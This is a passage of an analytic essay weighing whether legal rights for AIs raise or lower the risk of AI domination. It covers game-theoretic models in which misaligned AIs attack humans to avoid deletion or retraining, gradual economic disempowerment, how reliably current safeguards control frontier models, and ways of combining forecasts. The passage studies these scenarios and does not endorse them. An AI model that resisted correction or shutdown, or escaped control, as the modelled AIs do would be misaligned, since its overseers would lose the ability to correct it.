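In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky used the example of horses to make a harsher point about comparative advantage. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* discusses the same example. Yudkowsky accepts the theory, and works through a case in which two countries both save labour by trading hot dogs for buns. But the theory compares trading with not trading, and assumes that both sides go on existing either way. It leaves out the option of taking what the other side has. European settlers could have traded with Native Americans and left them their land, but the land was worth more to the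 settlers than the trade.

He also does not think a superintelligent AI would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. The same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who wants it. An AI that collected all the Sun's energy would lose very little by letting Earth's share through, but it would need a reason to do so.

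But Arnault doesn't take $77 from other people either, partly because of the law. Yudkowsky's argument is about AIs that no law can restrain, so it supports the takeover version and is less relevant to AIs that buy what they want. Under a working property law, humans could also own property, which horses never could. A farmer who owns her field gets richer when AIs bid for it, but her tenant, who owns no land, goes hungry. The state's willingness to enforce people's claims is their main protection in either case, and the value of their work adds only a little.

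### Losing influence without AI rights

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that states would stay willing. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and pay for work has made up about 60% of national income for more than a century. People therefore take part in most transactions as workers and consumers. Without wages, they would lose both roles, and firms would start making what the owners of the machines want.

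This could happen without any AI plotting it. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to one that does not. Employers have to pay human workers a minimum wage, keep them safe and pay taxes on their wages, but few such rules apply to software. Young people stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which gives firms even more reason to automate those jobs.

Kulveit and colleagues think states built schools and widened the vote largely because they needed citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. They compare a state funded by AI profits to a "rentier state", which lives on oil or similar income and can give its people less attention. If machines also staffed the police and army, there would be no human officers or soldiers to refuse an order. Paying everyone a basic income would not solve the problem, because citizens would depend on a state that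 no longer needed them.

The evidence from oil is mixed. Norway earns an enormous income from oil and is still one of the most democratic countries, though it was a democracy before it found oil. Pensioners do hardly any paid work, yet politicians are very careful not to offend them. In both cases, however, the soldiers and officials are still human.

Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about politics. They think redistribution should become easier, since a government would no longer have to let people keep large incomes to make them work hard. They also suggest that people might keep some real power even when nobody needed their labour, because they could still do damage. The commenter from *Gradual Disempowerment* replies, with good reason, that biological weapons mainly threaten other humans and so would not worry a state that ran on machines. A government that did fear its citizens might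 want fewer of them.

None of this requires AIs to have rights, since shareholders could own the machines throughout. Kulveit and colleagues list limits on what AIs can own among their remedies, but they regard all such limits as stopgaps, because firms would profit from evading them and countries that adopted them might fall behind. A ban on AI property would leave the profits with humans, whom a government can tax, but it would not restore the need for other humans.

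### Whether a peaceful loss of power would be harmful

Some supporters of AI rights accept that AIs may end up with most of the world's wealth, and think this need not harm anyone if it happens peacefully. They compare humans to the landed aristocracies that dominated most societies before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocratic families lost their dominance over a century or two, but many of their members remained comfortable. New wealth came mainly from economic growth rather than from their estates, and some aristocrats invested in the new industries.

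Kulveit and colleagues cite the same history for the opposite purpose. They point out, crediting Beren Millidge, that England's landowners held most of the capital when industrialisation began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. The two uses are compatible, because a class can lose its power and keep its income. The same could happen to humans, who by this arithmetic would be about 40 times richer on average in the year AIs reached half. But that average would be little help to someone who owned no capital and rented a home on land that AIs wanted.

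The supporters also make a moral argument. People let children grow up, acquire legal freedoms and use them to become powerful, even when the children turn out to want different things from their parents. If an AI had a mind as sophisticated as an adult's, it would be hard to justify refusing it the same freedoms only because it runs on silicon. The comparison is fair up to a point, but children grow old and pass their wealth to their own children, while an AI could keep its fortune forever.

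AIs would still dominate in this future, but supporters claim that people could live well under it. A legislator who cares mainly about human comfort might accept that. Kulveit and colleagues would object because they consider it an enormous loss if humanity can no longer direct resources towards ends it has chosen, even if nobody's standard of living falls.

The aristocrats also needed continued legal protection. Britain's landowners kept their titles, their seats in the House of Lords and, for the most part, the protection of the courts while their share of national wealth declined. Russia's landowners lost legal title to their estates in November 1917, under a decree the new government issued the day after it took power.

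## Comparing outcomes with and without rights

The eighth premise is that domination is more likely if AIs have rights than if they don't. The most detailed case against it is Salib and Goldstein's game-theoretic model, which they use to argue that private law rights would help keep the peace.

Their argument is about AIs that are misaligned, can anticipate what people will do, and could do serious damage. Their model has two players, humans and AIs, each with two options. A player can attack, which means trying to permanently disable the other, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. Humans count as attacking if they switch an AI off for good or retrain it to have different goals.

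### Why each side attacks without rights

A developer will often want to use its legal power to replace an AI it owns, because an AI that shares 40% of its owner's goals is worth much less than one that shares 80%. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist. The police and perhaps the army would side with the owner, so the AI also has a reason to see people in general as opponents.

Salib and Goldstein assign invented scores to the possible outcomes. The first number in each cell is the AIs' score and the second is the humans'.

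| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AIs ignore | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans attack, AIs score 1,000 by attacking and 0 by not attacking. If humans don't attack, AIs score 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by not attacking. Whatever humans do, AIs score higher by attacking, and the same is true for humans. So both sides attack and score 1,000 each, although they would have scored 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the AIs with punishment wouldn't help, because it can't make an AI that already expects to be deleted any worse off.

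Only the order of the scores matters. If attacking a peaceful opponent were worth only 2,500 to each side, neither would gain by doing it, and peace would be possible without rights. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might describe the situation better, but they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

### Protections alone

Suppose the law forbids owners from deleting an AI or changing its goals without its consent, but still lets them make it work for them all day. Humans can then either ignore AIs or exploit them.

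| | Humans exploit | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AIs obey | 1,500 / 3,500 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

An exploited AI scores 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by attacking, so it obeys. Humans score 3,500 by exploiting an obedient AI and 3,000 by leaving it alone, so they exploit it. Neither side can score higher by changing only its own action, and both are better off than in a war.

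This peace lasts only while humans treat AIs badly. If humans left the AIs alone, the AIs could score 5,000 by attacking.

The peace that basic negative rights produce is also fragile. These rights give the AIs some of the 5,000 that humans would get from a one-sided attack. The AIs will rebel unless they get more than 1,000 of it, and humans will stop exploiting unless they keep more than 3,000, so there must be more than 4,000 to divide. Salib and Goldstein show what happens if the 5,000 becomes 3,999. Both sides still attack without rights, since 3,999 is more than 3,000, but the protections can't produce peace because no division satisfies both sides.

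Even when a division exists, the AIs may not trust it. Everything they gain from the protections is a loss to humans, who could repeal those protections as soon as that became convenient. States do repay their debts, largely because they want to borrow again, but humans would have no similar reason to keep a ban on deleting AIs.

### Trading instead of fighting

Humans and AIs can't make peace by signing a contract not to destroy each other, because if one side broke it, no court would be left to enforce it. But they can make small contracts. For example, an AI that is good at modelling proteins might design a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own goals. Without a court, each side would be tempted to take what the other provides and give nothing back, so neither would make the deal. If a court can award damages, both have a reason to keep their side of the deal.

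Salib and Goldstein score a completed deal at 3 for each side, far less than the 5,000 a side could win by attacking. But an attack can succeed only once, whereas the two sides can keep trading, and after 1,667 deals each has 5,001. For this to work, the AIs must be able to keep what they earn. They also need the right to sue for harm, or people could force them into deals by threatening to destroy them.

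There is some evidence that trade keeps the peace among humans. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review counted about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. But Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 even though they were among each other's best customers.

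Contracts don't rule out war even in the model. They make trading the best reply to an opponent who trades, but attacking is still the best reply to one who attacks. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and think the much larger reward from trade makes trade the natural choice.

How natural it is for both sides to trade depends on how much larger the reward from trade is. Suppose future trade is worth *V* in total, and one side thinks the other will trade with probability *p*. For that side, trading has an expected value of *pV*, while attacking has an expected value of 5,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*). Trading is better only if *p* is greater than 1,000/(*V* − 4,000).

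| Deals to come | Total value | How likely the other side must be to trade |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 5,000 | 15,000 | 9% |

If the two sides had 1,667 deals ahead of them, the slightest suspicion would start a war, but with 5,000 they could distrust each other a great deal and still trade. Passing a law could help in either case, because it would be a public sign that humans intend to trade.

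### Which AIs the rights would affect

Salib and Goldstein sort AIs by how a conflict with humanity would go. Humans can reliably control low-power systems. Moderate-power systems, which have roughly human abilities, might win or lose. High-power systems would reliably win and suffer little harm.

They think rights matter only for moderate-power systems. A high-power system has no reason to trade and nothing to fear, and if the first candidates for rights are that strong, they write, "We are dead either way." A low-power system won't attack, with or without rights, because it would lose.

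A moderate-power system without rights does best by attacking, so Salib and Goldstein regard conflict as practically assured. It follows that rights can't make war more likely, though they could make it worse by delaying it until the AI is stronger. That would take three conditions:

1. The AI has moderate power when it gets the rights.
2. It can use them to become meaningfully more powerful.
3. It gains so much that it becomes a high-power system, which has little to fear from a war and nothing to gain from trade.

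The reasoning depends heavily on war being nearly certain without rights. Suppose humans would lose half of all wars against moderate-power AIs. If war is certain without rights, humans face a 50% chance of defeat, and granting rights makes things worse only if there is a greater than 50% chance that the AIs use those rights to become unbeatable and then attack. But if the chance of war without rights is 20%, the chance of defeat is 10%, and granting rights makes things worse if the chance of such an attack is above 10%. This comparison leaves out other wars that break out despite rights, which would count further against granting them.

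The classes also leave little room for an AI that humans can control while it is poor but not once it is rich. Salib and Goldstein answer that such an AI probably isn't low-power, since it could get resources without rights by persuading people to help it or by copying itself across the internet. This answer seems hasty. The software business from the earlier example might save $10 million a year from its fees, and the courts would protect the money, but banks and police would be looking for it if it tried to steal that much. Humans would be fairly safe from an AI like this if it had no rights, and giving it rights would create the danger. No one knows how many AIs would be in this position.

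The model also doesn't score who makes the decisions. If AIs peacefully bought 90% of the world's wealth, that would count as a success as long as both sides kept trading. So the model can test whether rights make a takeover more likely, but it is almost no use for studying gradual disempowerment.

### How much the future has to matter

The figure of 1,667 deals assumes that a deal far in the future is worth as much as one today. Few people or companies see it that way. Economists represent this with a discount factor, *d*, which is the present value of receiving 1 in the next round. If *d* is 0.99, a 3 in the next round is worth 2.97 now. An endless series of deals is then worth

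3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3/(1 − *d*)

This is more than 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994.

In a footnote, Salib and Goldstein say they ignored discounting and that including it would generally just mean more rounds. That is true if the discount factor *d* is above 0.9994. At 0.9995, trade overtakes attack after 3,583 deals instead of 1,667. But if *d* is below 0.9994, no number of deals is enough. At 0.999, even an endless series is worth only 3,000.

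Whether 0.9994 is a demanding standard depends on how often the two sides trade. At a discount rate of 5% a year, endless trade has these values:

| One deal every | Value of endless trade | More than 5,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 22,400 | Yes |
| Week | 3,200 | No |
| Month | 740 | No |

The total value of trade per year is what counts, so one weekly deal worth 21 would do about as well as seven daily deals worth 3.

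The paper's appendix describes a smaller game in which a one-sided attack is worth 10, a deal is worth 4, and there are three rounds. Three deals add up to 12, so trading is better than attacking. With discounting, trading is still better if *d* is above about 0.82, because an attack is worth only two and a half deals, compared with 1,667 in the larger game.

A different problem with the appendix is that its model leaves an attacker with 10 in total, whichever round it attacks in. An AI has 8 after two deals, so attacking in the third and last round would leave it with 10, while making a third deal would leave it with 12. But a real AI would presumably keep what it had already earned. A successful attack would then leave it with 18, so it would attack in the last round. Humans could foresee that and attack one round earlier, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so peace would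 fail from the start. A game with no fixed end would avoid this problem, and Salib and Goldstein say in another footnote that peace requires one.

Even then, gains from past trade can't deter either side from breaking the peace if it would keep those gains anyway. If humans and AIs had already made 1,667 deals, peace would be no safer than on the first day unless both sides expected at least as much trade still to come.

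As a rough illustration, suppose AIs own very little, and a war would destroy a fifth of the world's roughly $500 trillion of wealth and give them an even chance of getting the rest. They could expect $200 trillion from fighting, which would yield $10 trillion a year at a 5% return. For peace to be worth as much to them, trade with humans would have to earn them about $10 trillion a year, a little less than a tenth of what the world economy now produces. AIs that already owned more than 40% of the world's wealth would prefer peace even without trade, if their chance of winning was still only 50%.

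AIs might be less patient than assumed in these figures. An AI with a 50% chance of being replaced by a newer model within a year would value daily trade at only about 1,600, and would do better by attacking. Protection from deletion would therefore make contracts more effective, though that protection alone can't reliably keep the peace. The right to sue for harm would provide some of it if the right covered deliberate destruction. Humans can be impatient too. For example, a politician who faces an election in two years may care little about trade in the 2040s.

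Competition among AIs could also weaken their reason to keep the peace. If it drives down the price of their work, humans will get most of the benefit from each deal. Suppose the AIs' share falls from 3 to 0.3. Daily trade, discounted at 5% a year, would then be worth about 2,200 to them, well below the 5,000 they could get by attacking.

### When one side is getting stronger

The scores in the repeated game stay the same from one round to the next, but AIs are becoming more powerful. Political scientists have studied how such shifts in power affect states. In 1995 James Fearon pointed out that because war is destructive, there should usually be some peaceful settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. One reason they may fail to reach it is that a state growing stronger can't credibly promise not to demand more later. Robert Powell argued in 2006 that large, rapid shifts in power lead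 to several kinds of war.

In Salib and Goldstein's bargaining example, humans and AIs dispute 100 units of resources. A war would destroy 20 of them, and each side would have an even chance of winning, so each can expect 40 from fighting. Any division that gives both sides more than 40 is better for both than war.

Suppose that AIs will later be able to win a war 90% of the time. They could then expect 72 from fighting, which is 90% of the surviving 80, so they would accept no less in a peaceful settlement. That leaves humans at most 28. Humans can still get 40 by fighting now, so they attack. The AIs could promise to settle for less, but once they were strong, no court could enforce that promise.

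Trade can prevent this war if it adds enough to the total, and how much is enough depends on what a later war would do to the gains. If the AIs could seize the gains along with everything else, humans would be left with 28% of the larger total. Trade would then have to raise the total by about 43%, to 143, to give humans 40. But Salib and Goldstein argue that war destroys the gains from trade, because it kills the workers and wrecks the resources. If war destroyed all the gains, the AIs could still expect only 72 from fighting, and a total of 112 would leave humans with 40. Trade would then have to add only 12%, which is about as much as the world economy grows in four years.

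| AIs' later chance of winning | Trade must add, if war destroys the gains | Trade must add, if AIs can seize them |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | Nothing | Nothing |
| 90% | 12% | 43% |
| 99% | 19% | 92% |

The true figures are probably between those in the two columns, and would move towards the higher ones as robots replaced human workers, because the AIs would then lose less by killing the workers.

In *AI Risk and the Law of AGI*, a short summary of their argument, Salib and Goldstein (2024) wrote that these incentives fail only when humans no longer have any meaningful comparative advantage. The example contradicts this, since humans would attack because of what they expected later, even if trade were worth an extra 10% to the two sides together. Private law rights could also contribute to the shift, since AIs could spend their earnings on becoming stronger.

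A slower shift is less dangerous. Suppose the 100 units arrive every year, a war would permanently reduce them to 80, and AIs leave everything to humans until the shift comes. If humans discount the future at 5% a year, they will prefer waiting to fighting as long as the shift is at least about four years away. At 1% a year, the threshold is about 18 years. Impatience makes peace more likely here, because people who care little about the distant future have little reason to fight a war over it. In the trading game it has the opposite effect.

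In his solo paper *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that shifts in power and failures of information are both especially likely between humans and AIs, because AIs may improve suddenly and their abilities are hard to measure. The bargaining example shows why measurement matters. If humans and AIs each believe they have a 70% chance of winning, each expects 56 from a war, and no division of 100 can give both of them that much. In general, no settlement is possible if the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 125%.

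His remedies include measuring AI abilities better, limiting how much those abilities improve, and letting AIs take part in democratic institutions. The last would be a large concession if AIs could outvote humans by copying themselves. His article with Salib takes no firm position on political rights.

### More than two players

Salib and Goldstein treat humans as one player and AIs as another, as many studies of war treat states. They suggest that this may be literally true of AIs, because the first human-level system might discourage investment in rivals, and all its copies might share one goal.

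That looks less likely now that several companies are developing advanced systems in parallel. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a trial assessment of the risks from misaligned agents inside AI companies.

With many separate AIs, attacks would be more frequent but each would be less likely to succeed, unless the AIs coordinated. If 100 independent systems each had a 1% chance of attacking in a given year, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one would attack. But a single attacker would face 99 others, and any that owned property and traded with humans would have reasons to help stop it.

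Humans aren't a single player either, and Salib and Goldstein rely on this when they explain why humans attack. A developer that shuts down a misaligned AI benefits from a better replacement, while everyone shares the risk that the AI will retaliate. A single decision-maker for all humanity would take that risk into account and might be more cautious. A national law granting AIs rights would restrain that country's developers, but AIs in other countries would still expect deletion.

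The gains from trade would also go to some people and not others. A shareholder in a company that supplies AIs with chips might profit greatly from peace, while a bookkeeper who had lost her job might vote for anyone who promised to switch the AIs off. Other people might side with the AIs, as Aztec subjects sided with Cortés. Salib and Goldstein also point out that if two hostile groups each had AIs that served them faithfully, those AIs would be in conflict too. Trade between humans and AIs would do little to prevent a war with humans and AIs on both sides.

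### Where present systems stand

Salib and Goldstein classify today's AIs as low-power. Their example is GPT-4, which humans could turn off instantly if it misbehaved, but GPT-4 is several generations old.

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic assessed much newer models of its own. It judged it very unlikely that they were severely and pervasively misaligned without anyone noticing. If they were, it thought its safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Human control that would probably hold but might fail isn't reliable, so the low-power label depends partly on the models not trying to escape.

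In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that part of Anthropic's case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models not being capable enough, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

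On this evidence, the July models were low-power because of what they couldn't yet do, and that can change with the next model. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), released in November, drew on much more non-public information. It also rated the catastrophic risk as low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI's ability to speed up AI research. Such a speedup is one way power could shift too fast for a bargain to hold.

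Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes cases in which models broke into real outside systems during tests that should have had no internet access. But breaking into a computer system is much easier than surviving a determined effort by governments to shut an AI down, so these incidents aren't enough to classify the models as moderate-power.

People outside a company will find it hard to tell whether an AI has low or moderate power. A legislator who wanted to grant rights only to AIs at one of these levels would need independent tests of whether the developer could regain control of a system that resisted. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues had only Anthropic's internal report as evidence, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication.

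## Combining the premises into a probability

A legislator who can't tell how powerful an AI is can still estimate how likely each level of power is. To judge the whole claim, she must combine that estimate with her views on the other premises, such as whether AIs' goals would conflict with human goals. The obvious method is to assign each premise a probability and multiply the probabilities. Joseph Carlsmith did this for a related argument in 2021, while working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Critics have criticised his method as much as his numbers.

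### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning roughly an event that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential. He had in mind systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy, and that can make plans and understand what power would do for them. He divided the danger into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier steps had already happened. The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same steps to superforecasters, and Carlsmith reported their May 2023 estimates in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

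| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 80% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 5% |
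| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate given | About 5% | 1% |

Carlsmith's central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and could range from about 1% to about 40% with low or high inputs. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, from November 2025, he wrote that the technology Anthropic and similar companies are building has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, this time without giving a date.

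The superforecasters' figures imply a 42% chance that the first three steps all happen, compared with 21% for Carlsmith's. But Carlsmith gave a 40% chance that AIs which had done a trillion dollars of damage would go on to disempower humanity, while the superforecasters gave 5%. They also disagreed about step 6, which is largely a question of values. That step doesn't matter for domination, because AIs that ruled kindly would still dominate. Multiplying the probabilities of the other steps gives 5.4% for Carlsmith and 0.5% for the superforecasters.

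We can't simply reuse this calculation for AI rights. AIs that bought up the economy lawfully might never do a trillion dollars of damage, so the calculation leaves out most of gradual disempowerment. Carlsmith also counted only power that humans never meant to give up. He wrote that sharing power with AIs may eventually be right, but that people should choose to do it with full knowledge. A law granting AIs rights would be a choice, but people might make it without that knowledge.

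### Why multiplying can make the answer too low

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to about 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave him 75%. Trump's early successes were evidence that he was a stronger candidate than Silver had thought. In *Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky uses this example to argue that people can make almost anything look unlikely by listing enough stages and giving none of them a high probability.

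The argument about AI rights has seven premises before the comparison, so it is very vulnerable to this error. If each premise has a 50% chance of being true, the product is 0.8%, but if each has an 80% chance, it is 21%. Few people could say confidently whether 50% or 80% better describes their view of, for example, how much AIs would reinvest.

The premises also tend to be true or false together. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI turns out far more capable than expected. If it does, each of the seven premises has a 90% chance of being true, and if it doesn't, each has a 10% chance. Overall, each premise therefore has a 50% chance of being true. Yet the chance that all seven are true is about 24%, about 30 times the result of multiplying the seven 50% figures together.

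Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, made this complaint about Carlsmith's report in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* He estimated a 77% chance of catastrophe with a three-step version of the argument but 69% with all six steps, and he took the drop as a sign that he was making the same mistake. He suggested also listing what has to go right for humanity to survive. In his example, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and competent researchers who take the problem seriously. If these have chances of 50%, 75% and 60%, humanity's chance of survival is only 22.5%. So equally cautious-looking numbers can make either survival or catastrophe seem unlikely, depending on which one we split into steps.

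Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without all three. He also thinks that some arguments do have many separate parts. If someone predicts that lightning will hit you during a shark attack, just after you win the lottery, multiplying the probabilities is correct. He tried to choose steps that the argument for catastrophe needs.

Soares's longer list has the opposite weakness. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares, writing as So8res (2022), named more than a dozen things that must go right and put the chance of ruin above 90%. He admitted that they are correlated, because a society competent enough to solve one of these problems would probably be better at solving the others. Multiplying the individual chances would therefore understate the chance of survival.

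The superforecasters' answers give some idea of how much the method can matter. Their overall estimate of 1% is about five times the product of their six estimates. Some of that gap may arise because the figures are medians, and the product of the medians needn't equal the median of the forecasters' individual products.

Another problem is that humans may get through one period safely and still be dominated later. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that Carlsmith's steps are about avoiding a catastrophe, when the goal should be a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The objection applies well to gradual disempowerment. If AIs own 5% of the world's wealth after 20 years and their share is still rising, humans have avoided domination so far, but the risk remains.

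### Adding separate routes

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in one route to an outcome leaves out every other route to it. For this reason, Carlsmith accepted that his figure was a lower bound, though he thought the other routes added only a percentage point or two.

The routes matter more for AI rights, because AIs might dominate by takeover, by gradual economic loss or by sheer numbers. Suppose, with invented figures, that these have chances of 10%, 20% and 5%. If no two of them can happen together, the total chance of domination is 35%. If they are independent, it is 31.6%, because adding the three chances counts some futures more than once. If the two less likely routes happen only in futures where gradual loss also happens, it is 20%.

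*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* explains that adding the probabilities of many routes to an outcome can also push the answer too high, because slight overestimates build up. Hardly anyone can reliably tell a 2% risk from a 5% one, but ten routes at 2% each come to 20%, while ten at 5% come to 50%.

The routes must also lead to the same outcome. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* gives a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from losing control of AI and another 6% from other disasters involving AI, for a total of 12%. Both figures apply only if, by 2070, someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans across most kinds of work. Only the first figure is much use for judging domination, because humans could destroy themselves in a war fought with AI weapons without AIs ever being in charge.

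### The difference that rights make

Suppose a legislator avoids all these errors and concludes that AIs with rights would have a 20% chance of dominating. To decide how to vote, she also needs to know the chance if AIs don't have rights. If it is 18%, granting rights raises the risk by two percentage points, but if it is 30%, granting them lowers it by ten. The eighth premise is about this difference.

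All numbers in the following illustration are invented. Two assessors, Ines and Tom, agree on how likely it is that the first AIs with rights will be low-power, moderate-power or high-power. In each cell, the first figure is the chance of AI domination if AIs don't have rights, and the second is the chance if they do.

| Power of the first AIs with rights | How likely | Ines | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|
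| Low | 50% | 1% → 3% | 1% → 3% |
| Moderate | 40% | 50% → 30% | 20% → 45% |
| High | 10% | 95% → 95% | 95% → 95% |
| Total risk | | 30% → 23% | 18% → 29% |

To get Ines's 30%, we multiply each risk without rights by how likely that kind of AI is and add the results, which gives 0.5 + 20 + 9.5. With rights, the same calculation gives 1.5 + 12 + 9.5, or 23%. So Ines would vote for rights and Tom against them, though they give the same figures for everything except moderate-power systems.

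Ines accepts most of Salib and Goldstein's argument that moderately powerful AIs would fight less if they could trade. Tom thinks humans would usually keep control of such AIs as long as the AIs had no money, and that owning property would let them grow too strong.

High-power systems add 9.5 points to every total, with or without rights, so resolving how such systems would behave would not bring Ines and Tom closer to agreeing about rights. Granting rights adds one point of risk from low-power systems, because a few of them might use their earnings to become dangerous. Rights therefore lower the total only if they cut the risk from moderate-power systems by more than 2.5 points.

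The result also depends on how likely each kind of AI is. If the first AIs with rights had a 90% chance of being low-power, 8% of being moderate-power and 2% of being high-power, Ines's figures would give a 6.8% chance of AI domination without rights and 7.0% with them. She would then have a slight reason to vote against rights, even though she thinks they make moderate-power AIs much safer.

We can split the moderate-power row again, by route. Here a takeover and a gradual loss are alternatives, so their chances add up.

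| Route to domination | Ines | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 45% → 15% | 15% → 10% |
| Gradual disempowerment | 5% → 15% | 5% → 35% |
| Either | 50% → 30% | 20% → 45% |

Ines and Tom now agree that rights would make a takeover less likely and gradual disempowerment more likely, but they disagree about how large the two effects are. If a legislator thought gradual disempowerment was only a fifth as bad as a takeover, Tom's weighted total would be 16 without rights and 17 with them, so she would have little reason to oppose rights even if she shared his expectations.

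### What forecasts and surveys can supply

Most published forecasts are about how capable AI will become or how likely a catastrophe is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while LeCun thinks it is effectively zero. Field's survey found that many AI experts had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety, so expertise in building AI may not make someone a good judge of the risk.

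Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) bears on the sixth premise, about very superhuman systems. In April and May 2026, the institute asked its panel for the chance that, before 2100, most panellists would agree that AGI exists. To count as AGI, a system had to beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert and the median superforecaster both said 80%. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

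These dates may be too late. The panel's median expert also predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete 3.4-hour software tasks 80% of the time. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. The definition also falls well short of a very superhuman system, since a machine could beat most professionals one at a time without being able to outdo a government. It is more relevant to whether AIs could earn a living, which matters for the fifth premise.

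In the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier study, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, spent eight weeks in 2023 trying to understand each other. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

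Both groups thought it very likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% for the worried group and 90% for the sceptics. They disagreed about how soon AI would go far beyond humans, how often it would have dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. AI's goals are relevant to the second premise, and society's response is partly relevant to the seventh, which is about taking rights back.

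In the same study, the institute also asked when AI would displace humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future", which is very close to domination as defined here. The worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. By the worried group's estimate, legislators have less than 20 years to correct a bad law, rather than the centuries implied by the sceptics' estimate.

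The largest survey, led in 2023 by Katja Grace, who also wrote the essay on counterarguments to AI catastrophe, asked 2,778 AI researchers broader questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports that each respondent got one of three similar versions. One asked how likely AI progress was to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe" loss of power for humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the 1,321 people who answered it. Another version asked only about catastrophes due to human inability to control AI, which is closer to a takeover. Both versions combine the second to sixth premises into one number, so the answers don't show which premise a respondent doubted.

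The estimates depend heavily on who is asked. People at a public event at Harvard were asked a version of the first question beforehand, and their mean answer was 50.5%. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, since updated) reports that in March 2026 the mean estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5%, with about three points of that due to AI. The Metaculus figures exclude futures in which AIs dominate and most humans survive.

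*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) collected expert forecasts about digital minds, meaning computers that have experiences of their own. The forecasts bear on how strong the moral case for protecting AIs will be and on the version of the argument in which AIs outnumber humans, but they have little bearing on whether AIs could win a conflict. Salib, Goldstein, Chalmers and Tarsney were among the experts, so a legislator couldn't use the forecasts as a fully independent check on their arguments.

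### Why a general forecast can't settle the question

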